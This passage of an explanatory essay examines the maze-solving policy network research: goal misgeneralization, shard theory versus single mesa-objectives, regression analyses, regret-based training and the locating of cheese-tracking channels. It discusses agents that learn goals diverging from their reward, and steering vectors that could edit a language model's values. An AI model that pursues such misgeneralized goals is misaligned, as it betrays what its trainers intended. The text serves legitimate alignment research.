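# What small maze-solving networks can and cannot show about values in large language models

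## The question and the ideas it needs

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does from the numbers inside it. Most of this work is about what a network represents or how it computes an answer. A smaller part is about whether a trained network has goals, where in the network they are, and whether a person can change them without retraining it. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) took up these questions in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, which studies a small network that moves through mazes towards a piece of cheese. They reported that the network pursued several goals depending on the maze, that they could find parts of one goal among its internal numbers, and that changing those parts made it go somewhere else.

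The maze network is of interest mainly for what it might show about larger models. If a network this small has several goals with parts that researchers can find and edit, perhaps the large language models behind today's chatbots and software agents do too. The researchers drew part of this inference themselves. At the end of their paper, they suggest that "policy networks may be well-understood as pursuing multiple context-dependent goals" in general. In an earlier blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) conjectured that simple arithmetic on a model's internal numbers could deeply change properties such as how nice a language model is. Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, at first put the probability that the technique could quickly remove or modify a language model's values at 60 per cent. He lowered this to 35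 per cent when a few similar edits failed in the maze, then raised it to 65 per cent by 9 March 2023 on further results and related work.

### What a policy is and how reward shapes it

A policy maps what an agent observes to the probabilities of its next actions. It is often written π(*a* | *s*), the probability of action *a* in situation *s*. Here the policy is a neural network with 3.5 million parameters, or weights, which are the numbers set by training. Its input is a 64×64 colour image of the maze. Its output reduces to probabilities for five actions: moving in each of the four directions and staying put. The network has no memory, so it computes each move from the current image alone.

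Reinforcement learning sets the weights by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions which led to more reward than expected become more probable in similar situations. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the maze network with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm of this type. The only reward was +10 for reaching the cheese, which also ended the episode. Such algorithms usually discount later reward. With a discount factor γ a little below 1, cheese *n* steps away is worth about 10γⁿ, which favours short paths. Training ran for 200 million steps over 100,000 randomly generated mazes, all with the cheese somewhere in the 5×5 region at the top right (the training corner).

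The network never receives the reward as an input. Reward affects the network only by changing its weights during training. So an agent rewarded for reaching cheese doesn't have to represent reward, or even cheese. It only needs computations that led it to the cheese in the mazes it trained on.

While a network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers called activations. These change with every image, whereas the network's weights stay fixed after training. The maze network is convolutional, a design made for images, and its activations come in grids, called channels, laid out like the input image. The layer where Mini and colleagues did most of their work, about halfway through the network, has 128 channels of 16×16 numbers, or 32,768 activations. To compute the next layer, the network applies the same small filters to patches of neighbouring numbers at every position, so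 if the cheese moves left in the picture, the pattern it produces in a channel moves left too. Information travels only a short distance per layer. The network has "no global attention at all", as Turner and colleagues put it, and combines information from the whole picture only at the very end.

Large language models use a different architecture, the transformer. The input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has a vector, a list of numbers that each layer updates. In every layer, an operation called attention computes how much each token should draw on each earlier token and mixes in information accordingly. Text at the start of a long document can therefore affect the last word within a single layer. An activation in a transformer has a position in the text, but the design does not tie it to a position in a maze or any other scene. If a language model represents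 where the cheese is, or what honesty requires, the format of that representation comes from training, and researchers have to discover it.

### How a language-model agent comes about

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts over many steps, usually with tools, to complete a task set in text. Developers build one in stages. In pretraining, the algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gives higher probability to the actual next token across an enormous body of text. Unlike a maze-solving network, the model gets no reward at this stage for reaching a goal. But people wrote most of the text, and their motives affect what they write, so to predict it well the model has to learn a good deal about what someone with a given motive would do or say next.

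Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good replies and then apply reinforcement learning. The rewards come from many sources, including people's or other models' judgements of which answer is better, tests that a program must pass, and automatic checks of mathematical answers. Finally, developers connect the model to tools such as a browser or a command line. Some of the tokens it produces then serve as commands, and the results return as more text.

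The finished agent is still a policy in the formal sense, since it maps the text so far to probabilities for the next token. But it is thousands of times larger than the maze network, and it was trained differently. The maze network started from random weights and learned from a single reward for one object in one region of one type of maze. A language model has already learned a great deal about goals before it receives its first reward, and its rewards cover thousands of different tasks.

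The word "goal" is harder to apply to a language-model agent than to a maze network. Nobody tells the maze network what to look for, so any goal it has must be something that training put into its weights. A language-model agent gets its task in the prompt and can get a different one a minute later. Its "goal" may therefore mean either that task or the tendencies that persist from task to task. People who worry about a model's values mostly mean the tendencies.

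### Goals that come apart from the reward

An agent's behavior in training may not show which goal it has learned. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example in which all the doors in an agent's training mazes are red. Rewarding the agent for reaching doors is then the same as rewarding it for reaching red things. Only a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors could show which the agent goes for.

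Langosco and colleagues trained real agents in situations like this one and studied what they call goal misgeneralization: an agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend. An agent that blunders into walls has also failed, but that is a failure of capability. To make the distinction exact, they compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. On one, the path belongs to an agent pursuing some reward function *R*, with an average over the candidates weighted by their prior probability η:

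p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | *R*) η_agt(*R*)

The other hypothesis is that the path comes from a device, meaning a policy drawn without regard to any reward. The corresponding average is p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment and yet, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ), so pursuit of some goal still explains its path better than having no goal.

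This definition concerns only behaviour. Langosco and colleagues write of the objective an agent *appears* to optimize, so an agent could meet the definition without having anything inside it that should be called a goal. Mini and colleagues studied the network's internals for this reason. If researchers could read a system's goals from its internals, they might be able to predict what it will do in untested situations.

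One of their tools was the steering vector, a difference between the activations on two contrasting inputs, which researchers add to or subtract from later activations to change behaviour. For a maze *m* with cheese at position *x*, and with the agent on its starting square, the vector is

*v* = Activ(*m*, *x*) − Activ(*m*, no cheese)

and on every later move the researchers replace the activations Activ by Activ + α*v*. Setting α = −1 subtracts the vector. Turner and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary network that has only two activations. If these are (1, 3) with cheese in view and (0, 2) without, the vector is (1, 1).

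On the starting square, the subtraction is trivial because it restores the activations of the cheese-free maze. The experiment begins when the agent moves and the researchers keep subtracting the same vector, which no longer exactly restores those activations. For a language model, the two inputs would be texts, such as one that invites kind replies and one that invites unkind ones, and the difference between their activations would be a candidate "niceness vector". Subtracting a vector does not change the network's weights.

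### Many goals or one

The maze project came out of shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Turner had proposed as an account of how people acquire their values. Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), whose summary in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) describes values as influences on decisions that form through reinforcement and activate in particular contexts. For example, when someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre fires, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts then come more readily in similar situations, and the person has acquired a friendship shard.

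Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, set out the same idea for neural networks in general. His example is a baby who gets a lollipop onto its tongue by accident. The sugar triggers reinforcement of whatever computations were just active, including one that reaches for bright red disks. Udell calls a simple circuit like this a subshard. If crying brings the disk within reach, the circuit for crying is reinforced too, and the two circuits link up. A typical shard is a chain of many subshards that responds to a wider range of situations than any one of them. Because reinforcement strengthens everything that helped, simple learners should end up with many stand-ins for the rewarded thing instead of one. The theory was meant to predict a network's values from its schedule of reinforcement.

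Udell thought the attempt would probably fail. As of late 2022, the theory also had no exact definition of a shard and no procedure for identifying shards in a given network. Extending it to language models was a weak point from the start. Udell said the theory made confident predictions about reinforcement-learning agents but less confident ones about language models. He also held that reinforcement alone is too sparse a signal to produce the most intelligent systems, which would need self-supervised training as well. Pretraining on text is self-supervised, and the maze network had no such training.

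In the rival picture, an agent pursues one fixed objective in every situation. The description of an interview with Pope on the podcast AXRP (2023) contrasts this "ruthless coherent utility optimization" with "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". Hubinger and colleagues stated the single-objective picture most carefully. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Training is itself an optimizer, and its objective is the reward. If it produces a network that also searches, that network has its own objective, the mesa-objective, which may match the reward only on the training data. Whether a network is an optimizer in this sense depends on the algorithm it runs. A bottle cap, for example, reliably keeps water in but is not an optimizer, because it does not search.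 Hubinger and colleagues did not claim that every trained network is an optimizer, and they noted in a footnote that they were assuming search is enough to make an objective coherent.

One argument for expecting an agent to have a single objective appears in the exchange around the post *in defense of wrapper minds*, where a "wrapper mind" is an agent whose whole cognition serves one fixed goal. If training covers diverse enough situations and the agent still pursues the same target in all of them, it is hard to see how it could do so unless its outermost loop is aimed at that target. A reply in the same exchange is that this establishes consistent behaviour, and that a claim about structure needs a separate argument. The dispute matters for the maze network because its training was so narrow. If diverse training is what combines many goals into one, we should least expect a single goal in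 a network that only ever found cheese in one corner.

The two pictures are also closer than they sound. Udell thought of shards as what a utility function looks like in an agent too small to hold a whole one, and expected that shards which bargained perfectly with one another would jointly resemble a single maximizer. And an agent with one fixed objective can easily go to different places in different mazes. Suppose it values both cheese and the top-right corner, but values each less the longer the walk to it. It will take the cheese when the cheese is near and otherwise go to the corner. Telling the two pictures apart therefore requires looking at what the choice depends on and how the network computes it, not just counting destinations.

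### Four claims that might carry over

Four separate claims could travel from the maze network to a language-model agent:

- The agent has several goals, and the context determines which of them drives its behaviour.
- Researchers can locate parts of a goal in a small, identifiable set of activations. (Mini and colleagues themselves call the cheese representation "redundant" and "distributed", because several channels carry the same information. "Localized" means only that someone can point to the channels.)
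- Changing those activations changes what the agent pursues, without retraining.
- Someone who knows what training rewarded, and in which circumstances, can predict the goals.

None of them implies the others. A model might have a dozen context-dependent goals spread across so many activations that nobody finds one. A single goal might be represented in an obvious place, where it is easy to edit. Goals that are easy to edit might still depend more on the random starting weights than on the reward.

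The claims about locating and editing are largely claims that a method, applied to a network, will find or change something goal-like. The claims about several goals and their origin in training are about minds, meaning what trained models are like whether or not anyone has a tool to inspect them. The method can succeed without proving much about minds. For example, a steering vector for politeness could work in a model that has one overriding goal and can pursue it more or less politely. A failed search for goals would not show that a model has none either, because the vector may have come from the wrong pair of texts or the wrong layer.

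## What the maze network learned from a narrow set of training mazes

Two of the four claims are that training gives an agent several context-dependent goals and that the agent's history of reward predicts which ones. For the maze network, the evidence on both claims is its behaviour in mazes unlike those it trained on. Interpreting that evidence requires knowing what the training mazes had in common, because a network can learn to tell the cheese from the top-right corner only in mazes where the two are in different places.

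### The training mazes and the test

The maze network whose internals Mini and colleagues studied is the fifth of 15 that Langosco and colleagues trained in the same way except for where the cheese could be. For the *n*-th network, the cheese was on a random open square among the *n*×*n* squares at the top right. It was always in the corner for the first network, and it could be anywhere in mazes up to 15 squares wide for the fifteenth.

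The mazes were also much alike. The generator uses Kruskal's algorithm, which starts from separate cells and removes the walls between them in random order, skipping any wall whose removal would create a loop. The resulting maze has no loops or closed-off parts, so there is exactly one direct path between any two open squares. Every maze has an odd number of squares per side, from 3 to 25. With rows and columns numbered from zero, squares with two even coordinates are always open and squares with two odd coordinates are always walls. In a full-size maze, this fixes 313 of the 625 squares. Of the other 312, exactly 168 are open, because it takes 168 openings to join 169 cells without making a loop. Nearby squares also constrain one another. For example, if (1, 0) and (2, 1) are walls, (3, 0) has to be open, or nothing could reach (2, 0). A network that only ever saw such mazes could come to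 rely on these patterns, and its skill might not carry over to mazes with loops or open spaces.

The cheese's position varied even less. In a full-size maze, the training corner contains at most 17 of the 337 open squares. In mazes up to five squares wide, the corner covers the whole maze, so the maze network did get some practice with cheese in every part of a maze, but only in mazes that small.

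Langosco and colleagues then tested their agents with the cheese placed anywhere in the maze. An agent that had always found the cheese in the corner during training ignored it elsewhere and went to the corner. Agents trained with the cheese in a larger region did better, but they kept using the corner as a stand-in for the cheese until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because the corner no longer reliably predicts reward once the cheese moves around within a region. The maze network falls in the middle of this range. In some test mazes it went to the cheese, in others it went towards the corner, and occasionally it ended up at neither.

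### Predicting where the network goes

Mini and colleagues asked whether features of a maze predict which of these happens. They ran the network once in each of 10,000 random mazes. Then they dropped the mazes without a decision square, where the network has no choice to make, and the ones with cheese in the training corner, which would not test anything new. That left 5,239 runs.

In this sample, someone who always guesses that the network will reach the cheese is right 71.4 per cent of the time. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, was right 82.4 per cent of the time on mazes held back from the fitting. It used three distances:

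- *c*, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square;
- *s*, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- *d*, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

Using three numbers therefore removes more than a third of the errors. The behaviour clearly depends on the maze, but much of it remains unexplained.

The published coefficients give the probability that the network reaches the cheese:

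P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = 1.355 − 1.405*c* − 0.577*s* − 0.516*d*

The distances in this formula can't be plain counts of squares. Suppose the cheese is 10 squares from the corner and, from the decision square, 10 steps away by path and 6 squares away in a straight line. Then *z* is about −21.6, and the probability of getting the cheese is below one in a billion, even though the network usually gets it. The researchers must have rescaled the distances first, presumably to give each a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If so, the formula gives an average probability of roughly 71 per cent over the whole sample, which agrees with the data.

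With the distances rescaled this way, a maze that is average on all three has *z* = 1.355, and the network has a 79 per cent chance of getting the cheese. Moving the cheese one standard deviation farther from the corner, and changing nothing else, gives *z* = 1.355 − 1.405 = −0.05 and a chance of 49 per cent. If the cheese is at its average distance from the corner but one standard deviation farther from the decision square by both measures, *z* is 0.262 and the chance is 57 per cent.

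These probabilities measure how often the network reaches the cheese, which is not quite the same as how often it pursues it. A run that gets stuck halfway counts the same as one that goes straight to the corner. The network also samples each move from the probabilities it computes, so a longer path gives it more chances to take a wrong turn. Peli and Alex, the team members who published the fuller statistical analysis as a blog post, acknowledged this problem. When they edited mazes by hand to check their results, they instead measured the probability of the first move towards the cheese.

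### Which distances matter

The individual coefficients are less reliable than the overall accuracy because the features are correlated. Cheese that is many steps from the decision square is usually also far away in a straight line, and the correlation between the two distances is 0.886. Few mazes combine a long distance of one kind with a short distance of the other, so a regression can shift weight between them and fit the data almost as well.

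In the main regression for the maze network, the coefficients for steps and straight-line distance are −0.577 and −0.516. When Mini and colleagues fitted the same three features to a smaller sample of about 550 mazes, the coefficients were −0.348 and −0.745. Both pairs sum to −1.093. The data therefore determine the joint effect of being far from the cheese quite well, but give little information about how to divide it between the two measures.

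A standard measure of this problem is the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − *R*²), where *R*² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features predict. Values above 4 are a warning sign. The two distances measured from the decision square have factors of about 4.6, while the distance from the cheese to the corner has a factor of 1.05 and is almost free of the problem.

Peli and Alex started with eleven features. Six of them beat the 71.4 per cent baseline when used alone, and for all six, a longer distance made the network less likely to go to the cheese. But in a regression on all six together, the number of steps from the cheese to the corner had a coefficient of +1.142, which, taken literally, would mean that a longer walk between the two makes the network more likely to go to the cheese. Peli and Alex treated such reversals as artefacts and kept only the three features whose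 signs stayed the same over 2,000 random splits of the data. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but they said it was not rigorous.

The evidence for the three effects is uneven. Dropping the distance from the cheese to the corner lowers accuracy from 82.4 to 75.9 per cent, so that effect is well supported. Dropping the number of steps lowers it only to 81.9 per cent, since the straight-line distance carries most of the same information. The evidence that steps matter therefore comes largely from the hand-edited mazes. When Peli and Alex lengthened the walk to the cheese without changing any straight-line distance, the network reliably became less likely to turn towards it.

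The evidence is weakest for the effect of straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. Dropping this distance lowered accuracy to 81.7 per cent in the original sample but did not lower it in a second batch of 10,000 runs. Mazes that change this distance alone are hard to construct, and the few that Peli and Alex made gave mixed results. In hindsight, Turner would not have made this effect a headline result in the team's first post. In the main text of the later paper, the team still says that visual closeness to the cheese activates the network's pursuit of it, but they are more cautious in an appendix.

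Unfortunately, the result for straight-line distance is the weak one, and it matters for the dispute between many goals and one. If an agent simply values the cheese and the corner less the longer the walk to each, only the number of steps should matter, not how near the cheese looks through a wall. Training also discounted later rewards very little. With Langosco and colleagues' discount factor of 0.999, an extra 20 steps reduces the value of the cheese by about 2 per cent. An effect of straight-line distance would count against this simple kind of single objective and favour something that responds to the sight of nearby cheese, as a shard would.

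The well-supported effect of the cheese's distance from the corner doesn't fit the simple objective either, but it might fit a slightly richer one. Peli and Alex proposed a candidate: an agent that gains a little every turn from being near the top right, gains a fixed amount from sharing a square with the cheese, discounts the future, and does not know that the cheese ends the episode. They doubted it would match the numbers but thought it was worth testing. The statistics establish that the network's destination depends on context, but not whether the network has several goals or one complicated one.

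Most of the other networks in the family show the same pattern as the *n* = 5 network. The networks with *n* = 1 and *n* = 2 never went after cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares. Mini and colleagues fitted the regression to the remaining 13, using about 550 mazes for each. The coefficients for steps and for the cheese's distance from the corner were negative in all 13, with the latter between −1.2 and −2.3. The coefficient for straight-line distance from the decision square was negative in nine, exactly zero in three (the fitting method pushes weak coefficients to zero) and positive in one. Even the fifteenth network, trained with cheese in a far larger part of the maze, was less likely to reach cheese far from the top right. But there is only one network for each *n*, so the differences between neighbouring sizes may be due to chance.

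### What the training mazes left undecided

In the first network's training mazes, the cheese and the corner were always the same square, so reward did not favor either goal over the other. Its two destinations can fairly be explained by this tie, as in the example of the red doors. What the network does when the cheese and the corner are in different places would then depend on the biases of the architecture and the algorithm, not on reward.

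A policy that walked to the top-right square and stayed there would have missed the cheese in many training mazes, whereas the network reached it in nearly every training episode. Going to the corner was useful but not sufficient, so reward favoured finding the cheese, and the network did learn to find it, at least when it was nearby. The mixed behaviour is more interesting for this reason than it would be if both goals had fit the training mazes perfectly and the network had learned one by chance.

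In training, the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner nearly always split inside the 5×5 region. Before that point, each step towards one was also a step towards the other. A policy that heads for the top right and looks for cheese only once it is close would therefore solve the training mazes and earn about as much reward as a policy that seeks cheese from anywhere. In the test, the network's behaviour looks like a rough version of the policy that heads for the top right first.

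Peli and Alex interpreted the blurring in terms of shard theory. During training, moves that led to the cheese rather than the corner earned reward when the cheese was close to both the agent and the top right. In the test, each kind of closeness gradually increased the probability that the network would get the cheese, roughly as expected if a cheese shard responds more strongly to situations that resemble those in which reward shaped it. This gives some support to the claim that training history predicts goals. But Peli and Alex got the impression that closeness mattered from watching videos of the agent, and only then tested it, so they used the theory to explain the pattern after the fact.

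A commenter under their post objected that the pattern exists only because the network is imperfect at finding cheese, which the commenter called "a pretty fragile / narrow / artificial condition". The commenter predicted that also putting the cheese in the bottom-right corner in some training mazes would produce an agent that nearly always finds the cheese, rather than one with an extra bottom-right goal. The commenter expected the same result if the cheese could appear on 25 fixed squares scattered over the maze, even though this is no more squares than before.

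Turner disagreed about whether the network had enough capacity, and also replied that the behaviour survives many small changes to training. Agents trained with a range of cheese regions were all drawn to nearby cheese, and even the fifteenth sometimes went to the top right. Ulisse Mini had also retrained networks of the same design and found similar behaviour. Turner partly agreed about scattered cheese, saying there was a good chance that training with it would produce something closer to an agent that seeks cheese everywhere.

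The two also made forecasts about DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns a model of its environment. The commenter would have bet at even odds that an agent trained with it on the same mazes would get the cheese in more than 90 per cent of test mazes. Turner would have been somewhat surprised by such a result. Neither ran the experiment in the thread. The commenter also guessed that the fifteenth network would reach the cheese in over 95 per cent of test mazes. This was apparently right, since Turner, who had the plot of its results, called it a nice prediction. That network was still drawn to the corner, but only rarely.

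### Adding mazes where the corner is wrong

Later experiments measured how much variety in training agents need to learn the intended goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents in three grid worlds modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. In one of them, Cheese in the Corner, the cheese sits in the top-left corner except in a share α of the training mazes, where it can be anywhere. They varied α from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the agents in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere.

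A short calculation shows why rare exceptions may not help. Let *V* be an agent's average return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always goes to the corner does as well as possible in the ordinary mazes and loses at most 1 in each of the exceptional ones, so

*V*(corner policy) ≥ *V*(best policy) − α

Training never finds the exact optimum. If it stops within a small distance ε of the best return, and α is no larger than ε, then the corner policy is among the policies it might stop at. Whether it does stop there depends on which policies are easier to learn.

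The remedy they studied is to choose training mazes by regret, the gap between the best possible return in a maze θ and what the policy π actually gets:

*G*(π; θ) = max over π′ of *V*(π′; θ) − *V*(π; θ)

A corner-seeking policy has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when it is elsewhere. A procedure that keeps picking high-regret mazes will therefore fill training with mazes that expose the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, in fully observable environments, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best return on any mix of the available mazes.

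They compared three training methods. Domain randomization, the standard method, samples mazes at fixed rates. PLR⊥ (robust prioritized level replay) stores mazes in which the agent's estimated regret is high and trains on those. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the stored mazes. In the main experiments, these edits could move walls or the starting square but not the cheese. Since the true regret is normally unknown, they tried two values for the best possible return: the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that maze, and the exact value from a shortest-path calculation, which would not be available in most real problems.

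In Cheese in the Corner, domain randomization produced corner-seeking agents unless at least about 10 per cent of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods produced cheese-seeking agents when 1 per cent of the mazes did, and some did so at much lower rates. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded at every positive rate tested, down to one in 100,000, in all three environments. But in a more complicated environment with keys and chests, ACCEL with the cruder estimate of regret did worse than domain randomization, because high returns were so hard to reach by chance that the agent's past returns were a poor guide to the best possible return.

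These results support the commenter's main point, since the preference for the corner goes away when training contains enough mazes with the cheese away from the corner. A *slight* change was enough in some cases but not in others. For ordinary training in Cheese in the Corner, one exceptional maze in a hundred was too few. In another environment, where a dish usually marked the cheese's position, one in a hundred was enough. In CoinRun, a platform game in which Langosco and colleagues had always put a coin at the right-hand end of the level, moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the failure.

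The intermediate agents also support Turner to some extent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took a single wall layout and moved the cheese to every possible square. As α rose or the training method improved, the agents found the cheese in a growing share of those positions. The change from corner-seeking to cheese-seeking was gradual, and the intermediate agents' success depended on where the cheese was, much as the maze network's does. Such context-dependent behaviour seems to be a normal stage between two simpler policies, and the amount of informative training data seems to determine how far an agent moves from one to the other.

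The 10 per cent figure may not apply directly to the maze network. The grid worlds are all 13×13, and their walls are placed at random with a probability of one in four, so they contain loops and sometimes cheese that the agent cannot reach. The agents receive a grid that marks walls, mouse and cheese separately, whereas the maze network receives a small picture. Their ordinary training mazes always put the cheese on the same square, as for the first of the 15 networks but not the fifth. The experiments also measured returns, which don't show whether an agent that always gets the cheese has lost its tendency to go to the corner or still has a tendency too weak to change where it goes.

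The maze result therefore gives only limited support to the claim that trained agents in general have several context-dependent goals. The maze network got its reward in one small region, and agents trained on more informative mazes behave more like agents with one goal. Language-model agents get far more varied training, although developers sometimes fine-tune them on one narrow kind of example.

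### Colour, shape and the random seed

Two agents with the same training history may end up with different goals, which is a further difficulty for the claim that training history predicts goals. Langosco and colleagues ran a second maze experiment in which the goal was a yellow line instead of cheese. They placed the line at random, so its location gave no clue. They then gave the agent a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It took the gem in 89 per cent of 102 runs, not counting mazes where the line blocked the way. The agent seems to pursue colour more than shape.

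Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined that result by training over 1,000 agents and testing them on more than 10 million episodes. They noticed that the original test was uneven, because shrinking the picture to the 64×64 pixels the agent receives made the lines disappear about half the time and the gems only about a fifth of the time. They drew new objects in pure colours and used 5×5 mazes without dead ends, which cut a training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes.

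Their first 100 agents, identical except for the random seed, mostly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as before. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line. The agents' input explains this better than the idea that they value yellow things. They receive separate red, green and blue values for each pixel. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can detect a yellow line from the red values, the green values or both, and training doesn't favour any of these.

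On a plain black background, the agents split about evenly between a red line and a green line. An agent's choice there accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, and the rest is unexplained. Much of the apparent preference for colour over shape therefore came from which of the three numbers an agent used. The random seed, which sets both the starting weights and the particular training mazes, determined which number that was. Of 512 further agents trained to find a white line, only one was skilled and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

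Here the red and green colour values both identified the goal perfectly throughout training, and agents from different runs preferred different colours. The maze network's attraction to the corner is more consistent. Langosco and colleagues saw the same misgeneralization with several random seeds, and the two main effects had the same direction in all 13 networks that Mini and colleagues compared. Someone who knew the training mazes could have predicted that the top right would matter to these agents, but not whether a given agent would prefer a red line or a green one. Describing what that agent wanted as "yellow things" or "lines" would also have been wrong. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of one model's behaviour may not hold after retraining with another seed, and they point out that training hundreds of copies of the largest models to check is not feasible.

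## Why the cheese's position was easy to find inside the network

The claim that researchers can locate parts of a goal rests on a finding by Mini and colleagues. At a layer about halfway through the maze network, 11 of the 128 channels had high values at the cheese's location, and the team spotted them by looking at pictures of the channels. Whether a search could be this easy in other systems depends on how much of the result came from the network's design and how much from what it learned.

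### From the picture to the channels

The network follows a standard design called IMPALA, which processes an image in three blocks of five convolutional layers each. Each number a convolutional layer outputs is a weighted sum of the numbers in a 3×3 patch of every input channel. In the source code of duo_ai, a Python package that includes the design, each block starts with one convolution, followed by max pooling. Max pooling slides a 3×3 window over the grid two steps at a time and keeps only the largest number in each window, which halves the grid's width and height. Two residual blocks follow, and each applies two more convolutions and adds the result to its own input. Before each of these convolutions, a rectifier sets negative numbers to zero.

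The picture enters as 64×64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 numbers. The first block reduces the grids to 32×32 and the second to 16×16. *Impoola* (2025), a study of a variant of the design, lists the same two sizes for 64×64 images. The third block reduces the grids to 8×8. Up to this point, every channel is laid out like the picture. The network then puts all the numbers into one list and passes it through a fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for every number on the list. The action probabilities are computed from that layer's output.

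Mini and colleagues studied the layer at the end of the first residual block in the network's second block, after eight of the 15 convolutions.

### Why the high values move with the cheese

A convolution uses the same weights at every position. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, write the number that output channel *i* has at position (α, β), before any rectifier, as

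*u*ᵢ(α, β) = Σ *U*ᵢ[*j*, *k*, *l*] · *X*[*j*, α + *k*, β + *l*]

*X* is the set of incoming grids, and *U*ᵢ is the set of weights, called a filter. The sum runs over all incoming channels *j* and, for a 3×3 filter, over the offsets *k* and *l* from −1 to 1. The position (α, β) appears in *X* but not in *U*ᵢ.

Now let *T* be the operation that shifts every grid one step to the right, so that (*TX*)[*j*, α, β] = *X*[*j*, α, β − 1]. Putting *TX* into the formula in place of *X* gives the old output at (α, β − 1), which is the old output shifted one step to the right. If *F* stands for the whole convolution, then

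*F*(*TX*) = *T F*(*X*)

This property is called translation equivariance, and it holds for vertical shifts too. For example, a filter with weights 1, 2, 1 turns a row of pixels with one bright pixel, 0 0 1 0 0 0 0, into 0 1 2 1 0 0 0. If the bright pixel moves two places to the right, the output becomes 0 0 0 1 2 1 0.

Rectifiers and residual additions treat all positions alike, so they preserve the property. Pooling preserves it only for shifts that match its two-step stride. After two poolings, four pixels in the picture correspond to one step in a channel:

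*F*(*T*⁴*X*) = *T F*(*X*)

The equation is exact only away from the edges, because the network surrounds each grid with a border of artificial values before applying the filters.

The equation also describes a shift of the whole picture, whereas in the experiments the cheese moves and the walls stay. For the high values to follow the cheese alone, a channel has to depend on the cheese and hardly at all on the walls around it, and training has to produce that. Because of the architecture, a channel that detects cheese in one place will detect it everywhere. During training, the maze network never saw cheese outside the training corner of full-size mazes, yet the eleven channels also respond to cheese at the bottom left. The network did not have to learn this separately, so its ability to detect cheese generalized almost automatically, while its tendency to go to the cheese did not.

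### How much of the picture one activation can depend on

The sizes of the windows determine the width of the patch of pixels that can affect one activation. A window three numbers wide adds one neighbour on each side, so it widens the patch from *w* to *w* + 2*d*, where *d* is the distance in pixels between neighbouring numbers in the incoming grid. This distance starts at 1 and doubles with each pooling.

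| Step | Spacing *d* before the step | Patch width after the step |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 1 | 3 pixels |
| First pooling | 1 | 5 pixels |
| Four convolutions in the residual blocks | 2 | 21 pixels |
| First convolution of the second block | 2 | 25 pixels |
| Second pooling | 2 | 29 pixels |
| Two convolutions in the next residual block | 4 | 45 pixels |

An activation at the layer the team studied can therefore depend on at most 45×45 pixels, about half the area of the picture. An activation in the top-left corner can depend on only 23×23 pixels, because the rest of its patch lies outside the picture. By the last convolution, the same calculation gives a patch 141 pixels wide, which is wider than the picture, so activations there can in principle depend on the whole maze.

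These figures are upper limits. In their blog post, Mini and colleagues reported that cheese in the top-left corner affects only 5×5 of the 16×16 activations in a channel at this layer, and cheese in the middle affects 10×10. By calculation, a single pixel could affect up to 6×6 in the corner and 11×11 or 12×12 in the middle. The small difference is unsurprising because a pixel's influence reaches the edge of a patch by very few routes, and pooling or a rectifier can easily remove it.

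The maze grid has 25 squares a side, so one square is 64/25 = 2.56 pixels wide, and the patch of 45 pixels covers about 17.6 squares. One step in a channel is four pixels, or about 1.56 squares. With columns numbered from zero, the centre of maze column *c* falls in channel column

*g* = the whole-number part of 0.64 × (*c* + 0.5)

The middle column of the maze, number 12, falls in channel column 8. Maze columns 23 and 24 both fall in channel column 15, so an activation does not correspond to exactly one maze square. Moving the cheese by one maze square shifts its position in the channel by 0.64 of a channel square, and no move within the maze shifts it by a whole number of channel squares. The pattern in a channel therefore follows the cheese closely but changes shape a little as the cheese moves.

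A patch of 17 squares also allows a channel's high values to lie away from the cheese. If they always lay three steps to its left, the channel would satisfy the equation just as well as if they lay on top of it. High values on top of the cheese are more likely because far more routes through the small filters lead from a pixel to the activation at the same place than to one near the edge of the pixel's reach.

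### Finding the eleven channels

The search began with the cheese vector, the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the same maze. Because the walls are the same in both pictures, the difference is zero wherever the cheese has no influence. Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, looked through the channels that the vector affected and noticed channel 55, which had positive values at the cheese and negative values elsewhere. When he set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes, the network became slightly but reliably less likely to go to the cheese, and he saw no other effect.

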